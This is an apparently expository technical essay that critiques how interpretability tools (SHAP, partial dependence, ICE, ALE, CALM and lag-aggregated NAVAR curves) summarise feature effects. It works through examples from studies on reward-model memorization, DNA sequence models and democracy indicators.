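The third row shows the sign-changing effect of Kuskova and colleagues. For 45% of cases, a small increase in the feature lowers the prediction, but the value is still 0.90 because the rising parts lie further out and count for more in the correlation. The rare threshold effect in the last row never falls, but its correlation is much lower. An analyst who used low correlations to find reversals would investigate the threshold effect and miss the sign-changing one.

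The slope of the SHAP values can have the wrong sign in a model with interactions, as it did in the heart-disease model. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) uses the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ to show that main effects and interactions can cancel in a SHAP value. If the features are independent and have mean zero, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is its own term plus half the interaction, or $x_1(1 + x_2)$. When $x_2 = -1$, this SHAP value is 0 for every value of $x_1$, but the prediction still changes with $x_1$.

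When $x_2$ is between $-1$ and $-0.5$, the SHAP value rises with $x_1$ while the prediction falls. At $x_2 = -0.75$, for example, the SHAP value is $0.25x_1$ and the prediction is $-0.5x_1 - 0.75$. If $x_2$ is standard normal, 15% of cases fall in this range. The paper suggests adding up the absolute sizes of the main effect and the interaction separately, which stops them from cancelling but also removes their signs.

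### What reward models memorize

Researchers already report correlations of this kind. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to guide its training. A reward model learns from pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred. The researchers trained the same model 25 times on different parts of the data, leaving each pair out of five runs. They measured memorization as how much more probability the model gives to the correct ranking of a pair when that pair was in its training data.

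They then trained a small neural network to predict the reward model's performance on each pair, both when the pair was in the training set and when it was held out, and the pair's memorization score. Its inputs were features such as the difference in length between the answers. The SHAP values explain this network, not the reward model. The network is an imperfect stand-in, since it accounts for only about 33 to 63% of the variance, depending on the dataset and the quantity it predicts.

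For each feature they report the mean absolute SHAP value, the correlation $r$ as the measure of direction, a slope $\beta$, and an average rank. These are the first three for the user margin (how much higher the user rated the preferred answer) in PRISM, one of their two datasets.

| Performance on | Mean absolute value | $r$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the training data | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
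| Held-out pairs | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

They describe $\beta$ as the change in the SHAP value for a one-unit increase in the feature, but the printed formula gives the slope of the network's output on the SHAP value. That slope would be 1 for every feature if the contributions were uncorrelated, so the reported values probably follow the description. For a feature with standard deviation 1, $\beta$ as described is $r$ times the standard deviation of the SHAP values, so it combines size and direction but adds no information about shape.

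Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models memorize easy pairs with large margins, when they should save memorization for close calls. They also conclude that the models memorize quirks of the dataset, such as which chatbot wrote an answer, and apply simple preferences, such as for longer or more compliant answers, too widely to pairs they haven't seen.

When only the preferred answer fully complies with the user's request, the reward model does better on both training and held-out pairs ($r = 0.98$ and $0.99$), but the effect on memorization is negative ($r = -0.96$). The model therefore relies on compliance more for new pairs than for familiar ones. This conclusion depends on the sign of the memorization effect, since its mean absolute value, 0.05, would be the same if the effect were reversed.

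Many of the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a user belongs to a given age group. Such a feature has only two values, so its effect has no curve for a summary to miss. In an additive model, its correlation would be exactly 1 or −1 unless the effect were zero. Values between these extremes show that contributions vary among users with the same answer. In the second dataset, the correlation for memorization is 0.94 for users with at most secondary education but only 0.12 for users aged 18 to 34, so "positive" describes the first effect fairly well but the second poorly.

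Verhoeven and colleagues' curves show that the margin's two effects differ more than the correlations of 0.98 and 0.96 suggest. For pairs in the training data, the SHAP value rises steadily with the margin, while for held-out pairs it stays close to zero except at extreme margins. Such a curve can still have a high correlation. For example, $x^3$ is nearly flat around zero but has a correlation of 0.92 with $x$ when $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1. Some of the held-out curve's flatness may also be due to scale, since its slope is less than a third of the slope for training pairs.

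Verhoeven and colleagues describe the effects of length and complexity as fairly linear, so the correlation leaves out little about them. For emotional tone, the reward model tends to rank pairs more easily when the answers differ strongly in emotion, and they fit quadratic trends to the emotion curves after grouping the emotions by sentiment. A symmetric U-shaped effect would have a correlation of 0. For the emotion "realization", the correlation on held-out PRISM pairs is −0.06, which could mean that it matters at both extremes, that its effect depends on other features, or that the network has learned mostly noise.

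## What response curves keep and how they are estimated

A curve of a feature's contribution against its value can often show why a correlation like the one for "realization" is close to zero. But analysts draw several kinds of curve, and when features interact or depend on each other, two kinds can slope in opposite directions for the same feature.

### Five kinds of curve

An additive model's component functions are already response curves. Backfitting, the classic way to fit them, starts with flat curves and takes the features in turn. For each feature, it subtracts all the other curves from the target, fits a new curve to what remains, and centres it. It repeats the cycle until the curves stop changing. Newer programs build the curves from small decision trees or neural networks, but the whole model is still the curves plus a constant.

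Other models need an extra step, such as a SHAP dependence plot. The analyst computes a feature's SHAP value for every case and plots it against the feature's value, one dot per case. The dots scatter vertically when the feature interacts with others. Bordt and von Luxburg show that the scatter shrinks as interactions get their own terms. In an income model with ten features, the dots for age fall on a single curve once every group of features has its own term, but that requires 1,023 terms.

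Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced partial dependence, which sets the feature to the same value $x$ in every case and averages the predictions:

$$\text{PD}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x, z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ stands for all the other features of case $i$. For the blood-pressure drug, this gave 4, 4, 14, 14 and 14 mmHg at doses of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 mg.

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) skip the averaging and draw a separate curve $f(x, z_i)$ for each case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Patient A, who exercises for three hours, has the curve 5, 5, 15, 15, 15, and patient B, who doesn't exercise, has 2, 2, 12, 12, 12. The average of all five patients' curves is the partial dependence curve. Because the model is additive, the five curves are parallel, and subtracting each curve's starting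 value turns them all into 0, 0, 10, 10, 10.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE), which never move a case far from its actual feature value. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Cut the feature's range into $K$ intervals with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For each case, predict once with the feature at the upper edge of the case's interval and once at the lower edge, leaving its other features alone, and take the difference.
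3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and centre the result.

Before centring, the height of the curve at $x$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in N_k} \bigl[f(e_k, z_i) - f(e_{k-1}, z_i)\bigr]$$

where $N_k$ is the set of $n_k$ cases in interval $k$, the interval runs from $e_{k-1}$ to $e_k$, and $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$. With interval edges at the five doses, only the interval from 10 to 20 mg has a difference. It contains patient C, whose prediction rises from 4 to 14. The running total is 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, and subtracting its average of 6 gives −6, −6, 4, 4, 4, the dose contributions from the first table.

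| Curve | What varies | What stays fixed | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component function | The feature | Nothing else enters the function | Nothing |
| SHAP dependence plot | Which features are known | The case | Orders of revealing the features, and values of the unknown ones |
| Partial dependence | The feature, over its whole range | Each case's other features | All cases |
| ICE | The feature, over its whole range | One case's other features | Nothing |
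| ALE | The feature, within one interval | Each case's other features | The cases in that interval |

ALE needs two predictions per case, regardless of the number of intervals. Partial dependence needs one per case for every point on the curve, so a curve with 50 points takes 25 times as many predictions as ALE.

Friedman and Apley both warn that averaging the predictions of the cases that actually have each feature value also picks up the effects of correlated features. If the prediction is $x_1 + x_2^2$ and $x_2$ nearly equals $x_1$, the plot for $x_1$ looks like $x_1 + x_1^2$, although the effect of $x_1$ is a straight line. The response curve of a NAVAR edge averages over older values in this way, so its slope in the earlier example was 1.3 although the latest value's weight was only 1. A partial dependence or ALE curve of the same contribution would have a slope of 1.

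### Reading a curve

A response curve shows where an effect starts, levels off and changes direction, in the units of the feature. A good plot also shows how much data there is for each part of the curve. Friedman marks the feature's deciles along the bottom, so a tenth of the cases lie between neighbouring marks. One of Friedman's examples is an additive model of 9,409 questionnaires from shoppers near San Francisco. In that model, predicted income rises with age up to the 45–54 group and then falls.

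In *SeqMaestro*, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) use curves of this kind to find hypotheses in DNA and RNA sequences. One of their models predicts whether a protein called PTBP1 makes cells keep or skip an exon (a segment of a gene's RNA), based on the 100 bases on either side of it. The data are 883 exons that PTBP1 regulates. The model is additive, and a language model wrote its ten features, which are short calculations such as the number of certain three-letter sequences in the 70 bases before the exon. It reaches an AUROC of 0.875 on held-out exons.

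Saveliev and colleagues describe four recurring shapes: a gradient, a switch, a saturation and a turn. The first three correspond to linear, threshold and saturating effects. The turn is more ambiguous, because they define it as a feature that favours one class at low values and the other at high values. A straight line that crosses zero also fits this definition, so the reader still has to check whether the slope reverses. A strip under each curve shows how many exons have each value. One curve turns once a run of bases exceeds four, and the strip shows only a handful of exons beyond that point.

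The point where a curve starts to rise or levels off can suggest an experiment. In mouse stem cells, a chemical mark that silences genes returns to some stretches of DNA sooner than others after the cell copies its DNA. The additive model's curve for the density of CpG (a C followed by a G) rises steeply and then flattens, and a decision tree fitted to the same data splits on the number of CpGs. Saveliev and colleagues propose that the mark's return changes abruptly with CpG density rather than gradually. They suggest testing this by inserting synthetic DNA with a range of CpG densities.

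The existing evidence for a switch is weak. A steep rise followed by a plateau is a saturating effect unless the curve is also flat before the rise. The tree doesn't establish a switch either, because a tree represents even a gradual effect as steps, as Saveliev and colleagues note.

### When opposite effects cancel

Partial dependence and ALE curves are averages, so they are summaries too. Suppose the prediction is $xz$, where $z$ is 1 for half the cases and −1 for the other half, independently of $x$. The partial dependence curve for $x$ is

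$$\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12(-x) = 0$$

at every value of $x$. The ALE curve is also flat, because the differences cancel within each interval. But half of the ICE curves rise with a slope of 1 and the other half fall with a slope of −1. If $x$ averages zero, a SHAP dependence plot shows the two crossing lines as well, but with slopes of 0.5 and −0.5, since half of each interaction goes to $z$.

An incomplete cancellation can mislead more than a complete one. If $z$ is 1 for 40% of cases, the partial dependence curve has a slope of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. This looks like a weak negative effect, although none of the individual effects is weak and 40% are positive.

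Friedman wrote that partial dependence completely describes how the prediction varies with a feature if the feature's effect is additive or multiplicative. For a multiplicative effect, this is true only up to a constant factor, which must not be 0. If the prediction is $g(x)h(z)$, the partial dependence curve is $g(x)$ times the average of $h(z)$. In the example $xz$, that average is 0, so the curve is flat.

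Goldstein and colleagues show the same thing in a fitted model. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the slope of one feature is 5 or −5, depending on the sign of another, and trained boosted trees on them. The partial dependence curve suggested no meaningful effect, but the ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling group.

They also modelled a trial that gave 156 patients either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. On average, the predicted outcome hardly differed between the treatments, but for individual patients, switching treatment changed the predicted depression score by up to 3 points in either direction. The model generally predicted better outcomes with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

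### Splitting the data into regions

A plot of a thousand ICE curves can be as hard to read as a table of a thousand contributions. Herbinger (2023), in *On Grouping and Partitioning Approaches in Interpretable Machine Learning*, instead divides the cases into a few regions and draws one average curve in each. Herbinger attributes misleading average curves to interactions and to predictions for parts of the feature space with little or no data.

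For interactions, the method centres the ICE curves, so that only their shapes matter, and measures how far they spread around their average:

$$H = \sqrt{E\bigl[(h(x, z) - \bar h(x))^2\bigr]}$$

Here $h(x, z)$ is the centred ICE curve of a case with other features $z$, and $\bar h(x)$ is the average curve in the region. A decision tree then makes the split on the other features that reduces the spread most, and repeats this within each part. For the prediction $xz$, with $x$ uniform between −1 and 1, the spread is 0.577 before any split. Splitting on $z$ reduces it to 0 and leaves one rising line and one falling line.

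Herbinger's REPID method grows a separate tree for each feature, and the later GADGET method grows one tree for several features together. Both choose one split at a time, so they can miss some interactions. Suppose the prediction is $x z_1 z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Splitting on $z_1$ alone doesn't reduce the spread of the curves, because half the curves on each side still rise and half fall. The tree then stops unless chance variation in the data leads to a useful split.

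### CALM

These methods explain a model that somebody has already trained. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) builds the regions into the model itself. Its conditionally additive local model (CALM) predicts

$$\beta_0 + \sum_i f_i^{(r_i)}(x_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the region that applies to feature $i$, and depends on the case's other features. Training starts with an accurate black-box model, by default the boosted-trees program XGBoost. The algorithm searches that model's ICE curves for useful regions, as REPID does, and drops trees that add little. It then fits the curves to the original data. By default, each feature gets at most four curves.

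In a CALM of hourly bike rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am it adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. An additive model has to average the two curves.

The curves don't always show the whole effect of changing a feature. In the bike model, the hour also determines which temperature curve applies, and the switch comes between 6 and 7 am. Changing the hour from 6 to 7 am therefore changes the temperature contribution as well as the hour contribution. The plot marks the switch with a dotted line, and an arrow shows the direction of the extra jump, which ranges from 36 to 334 rentals.

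On 24 datasets, the paper compares CALM with EBM, an additive model, and with EB²M, which adds a surface for each selected feature pair. It treats two models as tied when their scores differ by no more than the larger of their standard deviations across five test splits.

| Comparison | Datasets | CALM ahead | Level | CALM behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With EBM | 14 regression | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| With EBM | 10 classification | 3 | 7 | 0 |
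| With EB²M | 14 regression | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| With EB²M | 10 classification | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The extra curves never reduced accuracy relative to a plain additive model and often improved it. The paper calls CALM's accuracy "broadly comparable" to that of models with pairwise surfaces. That is generous for regression, where CALM was less accurate than EB²M on most datasets. Where XGBoost outperformed the additive model, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. It used about eight extra curves per dataset, while EB²M used 14 or 15 surfaces.

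CALM can also capture some effects that pairwise surfaces can't. In a simulation where one feature's curve depended on the signs of two others, it reached an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.990, against 0.711 for EB²M and 0.476 for EBM.

The regions are fairly stable. When the researchers refitted CALM on five overlapping parts of each dataset, all five fits gave the same regions for 71% of the features, apart from small shifts in the cut-offs. For the rest, an analyst who fitted the model once might have reported a condition that another fit wouldn't reproduce.

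They also tested whether people can read the curves. Twenty-five participants, about half of them advanced or expert in machine learning, answered questions about how the hour affects predicted bike rentals. They got 54% right with CALM's curves and 34% right with EB²M's curve and heatmaps. The study didn't balance the order of the two formats or the datasets used with them, so practice or an easier dataset could explain part of the difference. Participants still got nearly half the answers wrong with CALM's curves, so drawing a curve doesn't guarantee that readers will interpret it correctly.

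### Feature combinations that never occur

Partial dependence and ICE curves combine each value of a feature with every case's other features, whether or not such a case could exist. This can reverse the apparent direction of an effect, as in the four-point example from the discussion of SHAP averages. The model is $x_1(1 - 4x_2^2)$ and the data are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the prediction equals $x_1$ at every data point. But setting $x_1$ to 1 in all four cases gives predictions of 1, 1, −3 and −3, which average −1. Setting it to −1 gives an average of 1. The partial dependence curve is therefore the line $-x_1$.

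Apley found a similar failure in fitted models. The simulation had 200 cases with two nearly equal features, and the target was $x_1 + x_2^2$. A regression tree fitted these data well, but the data included no cases with a low $x_1$ and a high $x_2$. The partial dependence curves relied on the tree's predictions for such cases and were far from the true line and parabola, while the ALE curves were close to both.

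Apley then added noise to the target, switched to a neural network and repeated the simulation 50 times. The network's accuracy was close to the best possible, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. A model can be accurate on held-out data and still have this problem, because the held-out cases come from the same narrow band as the training cases.

ICE plots can at least reveal the problem. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each curve at the case's actual feature value, so a stretch of curves without dots lies outside the data. In a model of white wine quality, the curves of many low-alcohol wines fall with pH, then rise. The rising part has no dots, and the model has probably extrapolated it from high-alcohol wines.

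ALE avoids most of this extrapolation only if the intervals are narrow enough. With interval edges at −1, 0 and 1 in the four-point example, the algorithm moves the cases at (0, 1) and (0, −1) to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where there are no data. Each gives a difference of −3, and the case at (−1, 0), which is in the same interval, gives 1. The average is −5/3, so the curve falls between −1 and 0, although the predictions for the actual cases rise. Narrower intervals contain fewer cases, so their averages are noisier.

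ALE can also show a turn that no single case has. Apley considers the prediction $x_1x_2$, where both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages $\rho x_1$ among cases with a given $x_1$. Accumulating these slopes and centring the result gives

$$\tfrac12\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$$

(The preprint omits the factor of ½, which doesn't affect the shape.) With a positive correlation, the ALE curve is U-shaped, although every ICE curve is a straight line and the partial dependence curve is flat. Apley argues that neither the ALE curve nor the partial dependence curve is clearly more meaningful, since a strong interaction makes any single-feature curve hard to interpret. Someone looking for slope reversals should therefore check the ICE curves before concluding from an ALE plot that a feature's own value reverses its effect.

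### Errors in the fitted model

A curve computed exactly from a model can still misrepresent the process that generated the data, because the model is an estimate. *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) compares the partial dependence curves of random forests, XGBoost and neural networks with the true curves, using 50,000 or 500,000 cases simulated from known functions.

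The models recovered the curves of less important features less accurately. In one simulation with 50 features, three groups of ten accounted for 60%, 30% and 10% of the importance, and the curves in the last group were the least accurate. Correlation between features made this worse. The curves of low-scoring features are therefore the least reliable, which matters when an analyst looks beyond the top of a ranking for interesting shapes.

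Liu and colleagues also found that tree-based models made curves too low at the upper end and too high at the lower end. This makes a straight line appear to level off at both ends, like a saturating effect. The distortion was largest for random forests, and in XGBoost it appeared mainly with yes-or-no outcomes. SeqMaestro's additive model also uses boosted trees and predicts a yes-or-no outcome, so part of the plateau in its CpG curve could have the same cause.

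The type of model also affects how sharp a threshold looks. In the simulations, XGBoost recovered jumps and sharp turns better, while neural networks recovered smooth curves better. A gentle ramp in a neural model such as NAVAR could therefore be a jump that the model has smoothed, and steps in a tree model could be a smooth rise. Fitting both kinds of model is a simple way to check.

One way to put error bars on a curve is to refit the model on many random resamples of the data and plot how much the curve varies. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) develops tools for statistical inference from ALE. Resampling only the cases used to draw the curve, without refitting, gives bars that are too narrow because it ignores variation in the fitted model. Refitting still misses errors that every fit shares, so the refitted curves can agree closely on the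 wrong shape. Liu and colleagues split the error of some curves into bias and variance and found that bias was the larger part, and that curves were biased even when the features were uncorrelated. SeqMaestro's reliability checks don't cover such errors either. They test whether the same features return on random halves of the data, whether each feature is associated with the outcome and whether it is necessary to the model, and a feature can pass all three even if its curve is wrong.

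Goldstein and colleagues offer a test for one kind of false pattern, in which ICE curves differ in shape even though the true effect is additive. They fit an additive model, generate 19 artificial datasets from it, train the same type of model as the original on each, and mix the real ICE plot in with the 19 plots from these models. If the true effect is additive, a viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real plot. In the depression trial the real plot stood out clearly, but in the wine data it was easy to confuse with an artificial one.

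Another error in reading SHAP dependence plots is to treat the point where the values cross zero as a threshold. In the blood-pressure example, the values cross zero at two hours a week because that is the group's average, so the crossing does not show that exercise starts to help there.

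## A test on simulated data and on democracy indicators

In *Function-Valued Causal Influence*, Kuskova and colleagues test their case against scalar scores on simulated data and on democracy indicators for 139 countries. Because they know the true effects in the simulation, they can check whether the scores hide the shapes of those effects and whether curves recover them. The true shapes are unknown for the democracy indicators. The simulation supports their main claim, but the democracy results are harder to accept as stated because some of them conflict with the additive model that produced them.

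### Four effects with nearly the same score

The simulated system has three series. X influences Y, and Z influences only itself:

$$X_t = 0.6\,X_{t-1} + \varepsilon^X_t + J_t$$
$$Y_t = 0.3\,Y_{t-1} + g(X_{t-1}) + \varepsilon^Y_t$$
$$Z_t = 0.6\,Z_{t-1} + \varepsilon^Z_t$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are independent Gaussian noise, $J_t$ is an occasional jump, and $g$ is the effect of interest. Kuskova and colleagues vary only $g$, which takes one of four forms. For each form, they simulate the system 15 times and rescale the series to standard deviation 1. They then train a NAVAR model on each run and compute the score of the edge from X to Y. The last column below gives the average correlation between the true function and the curve they estimate from the trained model.

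| Effect | $g(x)$ | Mean score | Range of scores | Curve correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x$, clipped at −1.2 and 1.2 | 0.626 | 0.601–0.664 | 0.996 |
| Saturating | $x$, clipped at −1 and 1 | 0.650 | 0.630–0.675 | 0.996 |
| Sign-changing | $-x$ if $\lvert x\rvert < 0.6$, otherwise $x$ | 0.634 | 0.610–0.670 | 0.977 |
| Threshold | 0 if $\lvert x\rvert \leq 0.6$, otherwise 1.6 with the sign of $x$ | 0.632 | 0.605–0.668 | 0.968 |

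A single score of 0.64 could have come from any of the four systems.

The jumps take X into the regions where the effects differ. At each step X jumps up by 1.5 with a probability of 7.5%, and down by 1.5 with the same probability. Without jumps, X would stay near zero and the network would learn something close to a straight line in each system. The paper gives the jump size as 1.5 in the detailed description, but as 1.5 times the noise's standard deviation in the main text. At a noise level of 0.3, the middle of the three tested, the first version gives X a standard deviation of about 0.8 and the second about 0.43. The difference matters because in the second version X would go beyond 1 only about 2% of the time, so the saturating effect would hardly ever saturate.

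The linear and saturating effects are the same line, clipped at slightly different heights. Kuskova and colleagues clip the linear one so that rare extreme values don't dominate its variability, but this also gives it a plateau at each end. The two functions are equal wherever $|x|$ is at most 1 and never differ by more than 0.2. A score that can't separate them loses very little information, so only three of the four shapes in the simulation are clearly different.

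Oddly, these two have the average scores that lie furthest apart. The scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.015 for the linear effect and 0.011 for the saturating one, so the standard error of the difference between the means is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.015^2 + 0.011^2}{15}} \approx 0.0048$$

and the difference of 0.024 is five times as large. If the scores are roughly normal, someone who knew that an edge was one of these two could guess which by asking whether its score was above 0.638, and would be right about four times in five. But this wouldn't work on real data, where a slightly stronger linear effect would also have a higher score. The order of the two is also unexpected, since the tighter clip makes the true contributions of the saturating effect smaller.

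The scores are close partly because Kuskova and colleagues chose effects of comparable overall strength. If they had given the threshold effect a size of 0.5 instead of 1.6, its score would have been lower. The simulation therefore shows that effects of different shapes can get nearly the same score in a trained model, but not how often this happens.

Rescaling Y brings the scores closer still. Suppose X is normal with a standard deviation of 0.8 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. The contributions of the threshold effect then have a standard deviation of about 1.08, and those of the saturating effect 0.65. If we ignore the correlation between successive values of X, an effect whose contributions have standard deviation $s$ makes the variance of Y equal to $(s^2 + 0.3^2)/(1 - 0.3^2)$. Dividing $s$ by the square root of that variance gives 0.92 for the threshold effect and 0.87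 for the saturating one. A 65% difference in strength has shrunk to 6%, because a stronger effect also makes Y vary more. (The trained models' scores are lower than this, at least in part because the training penalises large contributions.)

Kuskova and colleagues also vary the noise level between 0.2 and 0.4 and the jump probability between 10% and 20%, and report that the scores change somewhat but stay close to one another. They report the same for the variance, the mean absolute value and the maximum absolute value, and conclude that the limitation is "dimensional rather than metric-specific", but they give no figures for these other summaries. The variance adds nothing to the standard deviation. The claim is surprising for the maximum, because the sign-changing effect has no ceiling. Over 2,000 steps, its largest contribution should be more than three times its standard deviation, compared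 with about 1.5 times for the threshold effect. A network might flatten the extremes enough to hide this difference, but we can't tell without the figures.

### Setting every lag to one value

To draw the curves, Kuskova and colleagues adapt ICE to time series. A NAVAR model with eight lags has eight inputs for each source, so there are several ways to "vary the source". They set all eight to the same value $x$, leave the other series alone, and record how much the prediction changes:

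$$\hat g^{\text{agg}}_{ij}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t \Bigl[\hat X^{(j)}_t\bigl(X^{(i)}_{t-1} = \cdots = X^{(i)}_{t-K} = x\bigr) - \hat X^{(j)}_t\Bigr]$$

They call this lag-aggregated ICE. It describes what the model would predict if the source had stayed at $x$ for the last $K$ steps.

In an additive model the formula simplifies a great deal. Changing source $i$ affects only its own contribution, and all the other terms in the two predictions cancel, which leaves

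$$\hat g^{\text{agg}}_{ij}(x) = f_{ij}(x, \ldots, x) - \bar c$$

where $\bar c$ is the average of the actual contributions. The first part gives the curve its shape and doesn't involve the data at all. The average over time steps only determines how high the curve sits.

Additivity also avoids one problem with ICE, because the curve never depends on combinations of the source with other series. The curve can still depend on histories that never occur, however. In the simulation, successive values of X have a correlation of only 0.6, so eight equal values far from zero are extremely rare, and the curve there depends on how the network extrapolates. Democracy indicators change slowly, so constant histories are more realistic for them.

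A curve for a sustained value differs from the response curve defined earlier, which averages the contributions over time steps with the same latest value. The table compares the two curves for contributions with two lags, again with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring values and a variance of 1.

| Contribution | Slope of the response curve | Slope of the lag-aggregated curve |
|---|---|---|
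| $x_{t-1}$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_{t-2}$ | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| $x_{t-2}$ | 0.6 | 1 |
| $x_{t-1} - x_{t-2}$ | 0.4 | 0 |

Setting all lags at once lets the curve show a delayed effect at its full size, as in the third row, but it hides the effect in the last row. In that row, the prediction responds to recent changes in the source and not to its level. A constant history contains no changes, so the lag-aggregated curve is flat, although the contributions have a standard deviation of 0.89.

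The same cancellation can occur in a simpler version of NAVAR that gives each lag its own function. *From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series* (Zaytsev, Kuskova and Coppedge, 2026) uses this version to find a network of edges. In this version, the lag-aggregated curve is the sum of the lag functions, up to a constant, so a positive effect at one lag can offset a negative one at another. The paper's edge score adds up the sizes of the lag functions without their signs, so it would still register both effects when they cancel in the curve.

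Kuskova and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves measure different things, but expect them to agree roughly when the latest value accounts for most of the effect. They check this with a single run of the threshold system, using four lags and 2,000 time steps. When they vary one lag at a time, the most recent has by far the largest effect, and the effect shrinks with each older lag until the curve for the fourth is nearly flat. They attribute the shrinkage to temporal decay. In the equations, however, only the latest value of X affects Y once Y's own past is known, so the true direct effect of the older lags is zero. The model probably assigns some of Y's persistence to X, since an older value of X affected the previous Y, which carries over into the current one with a weight of 0.3.

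### How much a correlation of 0.97 shows

Kuskova and colleagues measure how well the curves recover the true functions by computing the correlation between the two at 81 points, from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of X. All four average correlations are at least 0.968, and the lowest in any run is 0.961. These correlations are high, but curves with the wrong shape can reach similar values.

Consider an evenly spaced grid from −2 to 2, which is about right for a variable with a standard deviation of 1:

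| True function | Wrong curve | Correlation | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, clipped at 1.2 | Saturating, clipped at 1 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Threshold | Straight line | 0.942 | 0.968 |
| Threshold | Saturating, clipped at 1 | 0.966 | 0.968 |
| Sign-changing | Straight line | 0.946 | 0.977 |
| Sign-changing | 0 if $\lvert x\rvert < 0.6$, otherwise $x$ | 0.986 | 0.977 |

The first row shows that a model could learn the saturating function in place of the linear one and still get a near-perfect correlation. In the third row, the wrong curve rises straight through the region where the threshold function is flat. In the last row, the wrong curve never falls, so it misses the reversal, yet it correlates better with the true function than the estimated curves do. On a narrower grid, from −1.6 to 1.6, the third and fifth correlations drop to 0.952 and 0.973, slightly below the reported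 averages. Scale also doesn't affect the correlation, so a curve with half the true height has the same correlation as one with the full height.

The plotted curves are better evidence. In the threshold system the curve is flat around zero and then rises sharply, and in the sign-changing system its slope reverses. An error measure for the middle region alone would have tested both features directly. Together, the scores and plots are good evidence that a trained NAVAR model can contain differences in shape that don't show up in its scores.

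### Four influences on clean elections

The second study uses data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which experts rate countries' political institutions. Kuskova and colleagues take 16 of its indicators, such as freedom of association, suffrage and civil society participation, for the years 1990 to 2024. They keep only the 139 countries with complete data, to avoid filling gaps with estimates. With eight lags, each country's first eight years serve only as inputs, leaving 27 years to predict, or 3,753 country-years across all countries.

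The study tests whether scores also hide the shapes of effects in realistic data. It uses four edges that lead to clean elections, chosen partly because political scientists consider them important and partly because they "admit different interpretations". Edges chosen this way can illustrate the problem, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

| Source | Score | Description of the curve |
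|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression | About 0.2 | Flat, then strongly positive past a moderate level |
| Legislative constraints on the executive | About 0.2 | Large gains from low to moderate levels, then a plateau |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | About 0.1 | Flat, then strongly positive past a moderate level |
| Freedom of association | About 0.1 | None given by name |

The paper's next sentence is also about freedom of expression, but describes its effect as smoother and more gradual. Perhaps the sentence was meant to be about freedom of association.

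Kuskova and colleagues call the scores nearly identical, but two of them are about twice the other two. The pair at 0.2 best illustrates their point, because a threshold effect and a saturating effect share that score. A government acting on these curves would expect a small improvement in freedom of expression from a low level to achieve little, and a small improvement in legislative constraints to achieve a lot.

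The results also differ from the paper's opening example, in which judicial constraints have a linear effect. Kuskova and colleagues write that this scenario arises in their data, but in those data judicial constraints have a threshold effect too.

They also report an asymmetry between improvements and declines, but a lag-aggregated curve can't show one because the source stays constant in every history it uses. The curve for legislative constraints is steeper at the low end, so a country gains more by moving from a low to a moderate level than from a moderate to a high one. But a country that slides back along the same curve loses exactly what it had gained. Detecting a difference between rising and falling would require giving the model histories in which the source rises and falls.

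### Curves that should be parallel

Kuskova and colleagues divide the country-years into three equal groups by the previous level of clean elections and draw a separate curve for each. They report that the curves reveal strong regime dependence. But the curves of an additive model, split in this way, can differ only in height. The formula for the lag-aggregated curve shows why. For group $r$ it becomes

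$$\hat g^{\text{agg}}_{ij}(x \mid r) = f_{ij}(x, \ldots, x) - \bar c_r$$

where $\bar c_r$ is the average actual contribution in that group. If we subtract the curve of one group from that of another, the first term cancels:

$$\hat g^{\text{agg}}_{ij}(x \mid \text{high}) - \hat g^{\text{agg}}_{ij}(x \mid \text{low}) = \bar c_{\text{low}} - \bar c_{\text{high}}$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $x$, so the gap between the curves is the same everywhere.

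For example, suppose the contribution is 0 when the source has been at or below its average and rises by 0.3 for every standard deviation above it. Suppose also that the actual contributions average 0.02 in the group with the worst elections and 0.25 in the group with the best.

| Sustained value of the source | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Curve for the low group | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
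| Curve for the high group | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Both curves are flat up to 0 and then rise by 0.6. The low group's curve is higher because those countries start from smaller contributions and so gain more by reaching any given level.

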